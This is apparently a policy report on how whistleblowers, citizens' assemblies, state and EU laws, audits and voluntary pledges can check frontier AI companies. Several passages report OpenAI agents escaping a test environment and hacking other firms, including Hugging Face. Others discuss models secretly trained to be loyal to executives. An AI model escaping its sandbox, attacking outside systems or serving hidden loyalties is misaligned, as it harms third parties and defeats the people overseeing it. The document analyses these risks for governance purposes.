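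*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, addresses that problem of competition between companies. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of the site listed 1,171 signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher count the next day, and the total had passed 1,300 by 4 August.

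The open letter's signatories ask only for the ability to slow development later if necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI also published a statement of support, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The executives' support makes the request easier to grant, but the request does little to check their power.

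Politicians responded to the letter. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on slowing down, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). By December OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, as Zvi reports in *AI #197*. The “Pacing the Frontier” letter was not the only cause of these responses, because the hacking incidents had also alarmed people. The companies' voluntary steps also fall well short of an international system.

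### Why few insiders speak in public

Exposing something that the chief executive wants to hide is riskier than signing a letter alongside them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped them and released most former staff from their agreements.

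The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

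Owning shares in a company can keep people quiet even without a gagging clause, because a damaging revelation lowers the value of their shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. Few people will give up that much money, so whistleblowers need protection that does not depend on their willingness to do so.

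### What the law protects

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law on AI, a serious danger that the company has not dealt with, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology |
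| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, Congress or managers |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection applies from August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; Congress had not passed it by the start of 2026 |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer cannot use a contract to stop these reports. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law does not cover most engineers and salespeople, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

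SB 53 is also poorly suited to reports about power concentration. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. An engineer who found that executives were training a model to be secretly loyal to them might have no such danger to report. Unless the training also broke another law or the company's published safety rules, the engineer would take a legal risk by reporting it. A better law would explicitly let staff report secret loyalties and hidden training instructions.

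The EU's AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the act. If a whistleblower is dismissed, the employer has to prove that it was not retaliation, and staff can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI in November 2025. But most of the leading companies' researchers work in the United States, where the directive gives them little protection.

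Congress could close the gap by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced with support from both parties. The bill would let staff seek reinstatement and double back pay through the Department of Labor, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights.

State whistleblower protections may also be vulnerable. According to Wiblin, a critic of the draft, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of those duties, so if the duties were removed, employees would have less to report.

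### What finance shows about informants

There are too few cases to measure how well whistleblowing works in AI, but researchers have studied corporate fraud for decades. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, exposed 7%. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

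Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are mostly available in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries, though healthcare differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) offers a better test, because it uses court rulings that made such claims more rewarding in some parts of the country. In those areas, more employees came forward, and the government joined and settled a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the extra claims were not frivolous.

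Rewards may also deter fraud. Since 2010 the SEC has offered informants 10 to 30% of penalties that exceed $1 million. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar ones under state law. It estimates that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22%.

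AI lacks two features that make these programmes work. Detailed accounting rules define fraud, but many dangerous decisions at an AI company break no rule. Rewards also come out of penalties, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation, so even a generous share would look small to an engineer with several million dollars in company stock. A legislature could instead offer fixed rewards for reporting a hidden danger, even when the company owes no large fine.

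### When AI does the staff's work

*Pacing the Frontier* says the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Automation would weaken every option in this section that depends on staff being hard to replace. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because losing 700 people would have emptied the company. A company with 50 researchers and thousands of AI agents could offer those 50 enough money to stay, or manage without them. It could also hide a secret loyalty in its AI more easily, because there would be fewer potential witnesses.

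Staff at AI companies may gain power before they lose it to automation. While AI does most of the work but still needs human supervision, each remaining researcher matters more, and a few refusals could halt a training run. But they would probably be the best paid and the most loyal to the company's leaders, so it would be unwise to rely on them to refuse.

Winning lasting rules now would be safer, and Hollywood's writers have won a small one. Their contract requires some productions to employ two writers in addition to the head writer, and the 2026 agreement extends that rule to more streaming series. A similar rule for AI companies could require several people, with legal protection and access to the training records, to approve each new model before its release. The law would keep those people in place even if the company no longer needed their labour.

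Embedded evaluators could also act as witnesses, and their pay doesn't have to depend on the company's share price. They would need separate legal protection, because SB 53 covers a developer's employees and evaluators usually work for someone else.

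## Can citizens' assemblies give the public a real say over AI?

Company staff and outside evaluators can reveal what happens inside an AI company, but nobody chose them to decide what the company should be allowed to do. A citizens' assembly can show what the public would decide if it had time to study the question. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Unlike most of the politicians who receive their advice, members do not run for office, so they need no campaign money and have no seat to lose.

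### How an assembly works

In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. According to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of those, 177 volunteered to take part for four days. The organisers then chose 40 members by weighted lottery, which adjusts each volunteer's chances so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and political views.

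The weighting is necessary because volunteers are not typical. Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but the lottery reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. It did less to correct the share of people on the political right, who made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. Weighting cannot correct for whatever led more than 97% of the people invited to stay away.

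Over two weekends, participants questioned experts and two members of parliament, then talked in small groups with facilitators, who are there to stop confident speakers from dominating. They narrowed eight clusters of issues to five, drafted proposals and settled disagreements by vote. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

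An assembly's own power normally ends there. A government, a parliament or the voters must turn its recommendations into a decision.

### Ireland, British Columbia and France

In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Its first subject was the constitution's ban on abortion, which only a referendum could remove. Under the resolution that created the assembly, its report on abortion had to go to a parliamentary committee. The government also had to respond to every recommendation and, where it agreed, say when it would hold any referendum. After five weekends of hearings, 64% of the members who voted supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. The parliamentary committee recommended repealing the ban, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters chose to repeal it. Later that year, parliament legalised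 abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

British Columbia's government made a firmer promise when it asked 160 citizens in 2004 to choose an electoral system for the province. It said it would put any change they proposed to a referendum. Members voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. In May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the change, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% supported the change.

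In France, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially fair way. He promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to voters, parliament or regulators. The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days Macron rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and his government softened many others. The government later said it had carried out about 100 in whole or in part. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted about 10% as adopted unchanged, 37% as weakened and 53% as dropped. Much of the difference comes from how each side counted partial measures. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their work.

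The three differ most clearly in what the authorities had committed to beforehand. Ireland and British Columbia had set out a procedure, and politicians followed it. Macron had only given his word, and no rule prevented him from going back on it. Even a firm commitment guarantees only that somebody will make a decision. British Columbia held its vote, but the proposal fell short of the required threshold even though most voters supported it.

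Other differences mattered too. The Irish members answered a question that suited a yes-or-no referendum, while a list of 149 proposals lets a government adopt only the easy ones. Irish opinion on abortion had also been shifting for years. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, and Ireland has had failures too. In March 2024 its voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from a later assembly, after the government had changed the assembly's proposed wording.

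### Public assemblies on AI

Most assemblies on AI have had no such commitment behind them. While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, it asked 60 randomly chosen residents for their views on AI. They first met in February, two months after negotiators had agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act, too late to change the law that mattered most. The European Commission chose a more useful time in 2023, when it consulted about 150 citizens from across the EU on virtual worlds shortly before publishing a strategy on them. But that strategy was not a law, and AI was only part of the subject.

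The Swiss organisers call their results a "working basis" for political debate, and no public authority had agreed to act on them. An Irish patients' organisation, IPPOSI, held a 24-person jury on AI in healthcare in late 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury wanted strong legislation and regulation. None of these exercises has led to an AI law so far.

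Ireland may provide a better test. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended a national citizens' assembly in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice-chair urged the government to act on it (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Campaigners should ask what the government will do with the assembly's result before invitations go out.

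Brussels already has a regular link between its citizens' assemblies and its government. In autumn 2026 it convened about 65 residents to discuss responsible digital policy, and they will send their recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The discussion is mainly about whether digital services are sustainable and accessible to everyone, and a region has little authority over the companies that train the most capable AI models.

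### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted far more people than these assemblies have, usually on narrower questions.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Two more forums, on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024 |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | An experimental model, and one new principle for Claude in 2024 |
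| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public input on AI | Prototypes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | How a model should answer sensitive requests | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Meta, Stanford and other companies, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | What AI agents may do for their users | Published findings, with no product change named |

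Anthropic went furthest in turning public views into a working model. It used Polis, an open-source platform on which people propose statements and vote on one another's, then turned the popular statements into a constitution like Claude's and trained an experimental model on it. The Yale political theorist Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

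Anthropic wrote Claude's new constitution of January 2026 much as it had written the original, with a small internal team, the model itself and some outside experts. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the document also ranks Anthropic first among the people and organisations whose instructions Claude follows. The 2023 exercise showed that public input was feasible, but it left Anthropic free to stop asking for it.

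OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey on the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and an AI system ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This agreement is less reassuring because OpenAI chose the prompts and had trained the ranking system partly on human preferences. The company used the disagreements to identify possible changes to the Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

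OpenAI did not adopt two popular ideas, more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It had a good reason to refuse the first, since software that tailors political messages to millions of individuals would help anyone trying to manipulate an electorate. Participants had judged individual answers without hearing that argument, whereas members of a citizens' assembly would have heard it and could have rejected the idea themselves.

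The newer exercises reach more people but involve less discussion. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared losing jobs to AI. Both are useful opinion research, but the participants did not meet, hear opposing experts or vote on a proposal.

### Who sets the agenda, and who briefs the members?

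DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* objects that when AI companies consult the public, they leave out key questions, treat the answers as advice, and sometimes exclude people who know little about AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls the Anthropic exercise little more than "market research", because the company asked people how to adjust its product but never whether to build it. The same article quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that legislatures are too slow for him to do this now. Their slowness may be a reason not to wait for a law, but it is a poor reason not to hold an assembly, since the Swiss one sat for only four days.

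Governments can keep awkward questions off the agenda too. Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has partly addressed this through a permanent council of citizens, chosen by lottery, that picks the topics for its citizens' assemblies. Its parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. A similar council on AI could ask whether a company should train a more powerful model at all, a question that no company has put to the public in a binding form.

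Experts may also steer a group that knows little about a subject, and the Swiss assembly gives some grounds for this concern. EPFL's own Marcel Salathé gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day, one proposal was for long-term research funding and named EPFL as an example, and members left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard only one side may not notice what was left out.

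Members may equally have changed their minds because they learned something, which is the purpose of an assembly. They also called for a levy on AI providers and limits on what AI systems can decide on their own, so they did not simply adopt AI enthusiasts' agenda. Organisers can reduce the risk by letting opponents choose some of the speakers. The Irish assembly heard from campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate as well as doctors and lawyers, and invited submissions from the public.

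Even well-briefed members are better suited to some decisions than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly can say how much risk a society should accept and later judge whether officials respected that choice. Specialists should investigate technical failures, because the work is urgent and may involve dangerous information, but an assembly could set limits on emergency powers in advance. Those limits are especially relevant to power concentration because officials can use an emergency as an excuse to take control of AI systems and keep it.

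An assembly can do less by itself about a government that ignores its recommendations. Sponsors can commit in writing to a legislative vote by a fixed date and to public reasons for every rejection. Where citizens can propose charter amendments, they could try to make those duties law, so that an assembly would no longer depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. A vote by the legislature or the public also answers the complaint that nobody elected the assembly's members.

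### Using AI to run the discussion

A citizens' assembly has room for perhaps 200 people, costs money and takes months to prepare. AI can read thousands of comments, translate between languages and draft statements that a divided group might accept. McKinney, in *Integrating artificial intelligence into citizens assemblies*, identifies eleven such uses, from preparation to follow-up.

Sarabi (2025) reports in *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance* that AI tools analysed more than 4,000 long answers about a disputed piece of land in Fort Collins, Colorado. The city council and a civic assembly used the analysis, and the assembly agreed on 22 recommendations. Bowling Green, Kentucky, similarly consulted nearly 8,000 people about the next 25 years. Sarabi helps design California's programme of this kind, so he is not a neutral judge, but he does warn of "participation-washing",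 in which officials collect impressive amounts of input and ignore it.

The best experimental evidence comes from a 2024 study in *Science*, in which Google DeepMind researchers asked groups of British participants for their opinions on political questions and had a language model draft a statement for each group. Participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The study shows that a model can draft a compromise, but it does not show that people build the same trust in one another when a machine mediates.

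Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million project in which organisers asked more than 1,200 residents of Camden, London, about adult social care, then chose 41 of them at random to deliberate online. They held part of the discussion by audio only, partly to see whether it would help shy people speak. Several participants said they would rather have seen one another, and the organisers concluded that video was important for building relationships.

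Landemore wants to do this worldwide. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and models would draft a global constitution within months. People would then debate it online with AI facilitators. Eventually, national assemblies and a global one could amend or replace it. Landemore accepts that no court could enforce the constitution and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

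The plan's weakness is its first stage, in which the companies would question the public and use their models to summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average person, and some were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Readers could mistake a summary with that slant for the opinion of humanity. Landemore suggests having several models debate one another to create a record of their disagreements. But models from different companies may well share the same biases, which would make the debate less useful.

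Other safeguards don't depend on trusting the supplier. Organisers can publish the anonymised comments so that outsiders can repeat the analysis with a different model, and ask participants to approve the summary before anyone acts on it. OpenAI published its data in 2025 but did not check its final proposals with the people it had surveyed. Public bodies could also run open models on their own computers.

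The supplier would matter even more if AI voted for people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes software that would learn a citizen's views and debate laws with millions of other proxies. These proxies could make much more frequent votes practical, but if they shared a slight bias towards their manufacturer, they could sway millions of votes in the same direction. People might also lose the habit of forming opinions through argument, which is much of an assembly's value.

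*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and the Taiwanese official Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. It compares the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where everyone gains most by cooperating but each will give up if they expect others to. Evaluators could check whether a company had slowed down, but a rival might not trust them if the company had invited them and they used its own safety thresholds. An assembly drawn from many countries might be more credible to every side.

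In 2021, 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world met online to discuss the climate, a small precedent for a global assembly on AI. They presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow, but no government had committed to act on it. An AI assembly would face the same problem. It would also need the Chinese government to let organisers select citizens freely and let those citizens disagree with official policy.

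## What can the law require of AI companies, and do such rules work?

A citizens' assembly can recommend that AI companies open their safety tests to outsiders, but only a law can punish a company that refuses. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators were mainly concerned about accidents, terrorists and hackers, so the laws do much less to stop a chief executive from using the company's own AI to gain power.

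### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53 covers frontier developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the dangers of using a model internally before release. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and the EU's AI Act has comparable rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks.

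| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; an official code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
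| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

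Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published plan breaks the law. But the developer writes the plan and may weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The thresholds will also become outdated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, matching the ability of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eightieth of that in four years, and the developer might then no longer be covered by the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

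OpenAI has provided an early test of incident reporting. The agents that escaped its test environment in July 2026 spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and then sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, broke its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

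OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's two claims rest on much older laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He can seek penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 was a poor fit for the case because it defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.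 A model that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody may not qualify. Developers also file incident reports confidentially, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

Legislators could fix this by requiring a report whenever a model escapes its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Independent audits, in which an outside body checks a company's claims against its systems and records, are meant to catch companies that publish a plan and then ignore it. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo them. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the clause before passing the law.

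Two other Californian bills from 2025 concern the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, giving it good reason to seek the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. Neither approach does much good if the company being audited can still pick its auditor and threaten to replace it.

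The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

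Auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

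Much the same team also tested more frequent inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that factories in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited. However, the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. This suggests that more inspections achieve little unless violations have serious consequences.

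The comparison between pollution rules and AI rules is weakest on measurement. Engineers can compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe or free of secret loyalties. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, makes this objection in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wants lawmakers to settle what an audit would measure before they require one.

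His objection is a good reason to start with facts an auditor can check, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, who can change a model's training instructions, and whether any executive can use the model without leaving a record. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his state was considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the regulator could prevent these conflicts by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry.

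### Investigators who can impose fines

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models than any American state. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Most leading developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission gained its power to fine these companies in August 2026, so it has almost no enforcement record.

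The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a longer enforcement record. Since May 2018, regulators have been able to fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. They have imposed billions of euros in fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But complaints often took years to produce a decision, and companies then challenged the largest fines in court.

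Part of the delay came from a rule that puts the regulator in a company's home country in charge of cross-border cases. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The Irish regulator also tended to be lenient. It proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million over its privacy notices, and raised the fine to €225 million after other countries' regulators objected.

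The AI Act avoids that bottleneck by making the Commission responsible for general-purpose models throughout the EU. But this lets companies and foreign governments direct their pressure at one institution. The WhatsApp fine rose because other regulators could overrule the first one.

### When the company's own leaders are the danger

Most of the duties in these laws concern what a model might do by accident or when used by an outsider. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, but only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive told a model to hack a rival and supervised the work, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it did. Ordinary criminal law would still apply, but prosecutors would have to learn of the attack before they could enforce it.

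SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they prevent insiders, as well as outsiders, from altering or transferring unreleased models without permission. That would help against an employee who steals a model, or perhaps one who secretly tampers with it, but not against leaders who have the authority to give themselves permission. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk binds executives, but they can comply by saying nothing about plans that fall outside the law's definition of that risk.

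The EU's code of practice covers somewhat more, because one of the main risks it addresses is large-scale manipulation of people, which could include executives using a model to sway an election. However, the AI Act's preamble largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, as long as this does not affect people's rights. Someone planning to seize power might well keep the strongest model for private use.

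*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces the problem to how the EU AI Act classifies AI. The Act borrows from product safety law and sorts systems largely by how people use them. Regulators therefore tend to look at a system after its developer has decided what it can do, and pay less attention to who controls the technology behind it.

Audits could address misuse by leaders more directly if the law required auditors to look for it. Legislators could require developers to name everyone authorised to direct their most capable internal models, keep records that no executive can delete, and report any hidden instruction that favours a particular person or group. Auditors could check these requirements even before researchers agree on a technical test for secret loyalties.

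### What voluntary promises are worth

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

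Anthropic had already shown how easily a company can withdraw a promise. Its safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would make nobody safer while rivals carried on. That may be true, but the company dropped the pledge when competition made it hard to keep, which is when it was most needed. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets companies rewrite their plans.

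Companies keep some of their voluntary promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting their models from theft was only 17%. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so a secretive company that kept its promises would score badly.

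Self-regulation has had a longer test in the chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes, but the association did not punish those that ignored them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies' toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

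Similarly, a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimates that joining raised a plant's toxic air emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Joining may have protected members from criticism or tougher rules without making them cut their emissions.

Self-regulation can work when someone is able to punish companies that don't comply. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it improved safety. The companies knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry, and the institute could turn to the federal regulator if a plant's managers refused to cooperate. The White House accord would be more effective if a similar regulator could act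 against companies that broke it.

### One national rule, or fifty

Most of the binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states, so federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove them. The main attempt in Congress, a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers were circulating a new version by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

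Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a theory that existing federal rules override laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

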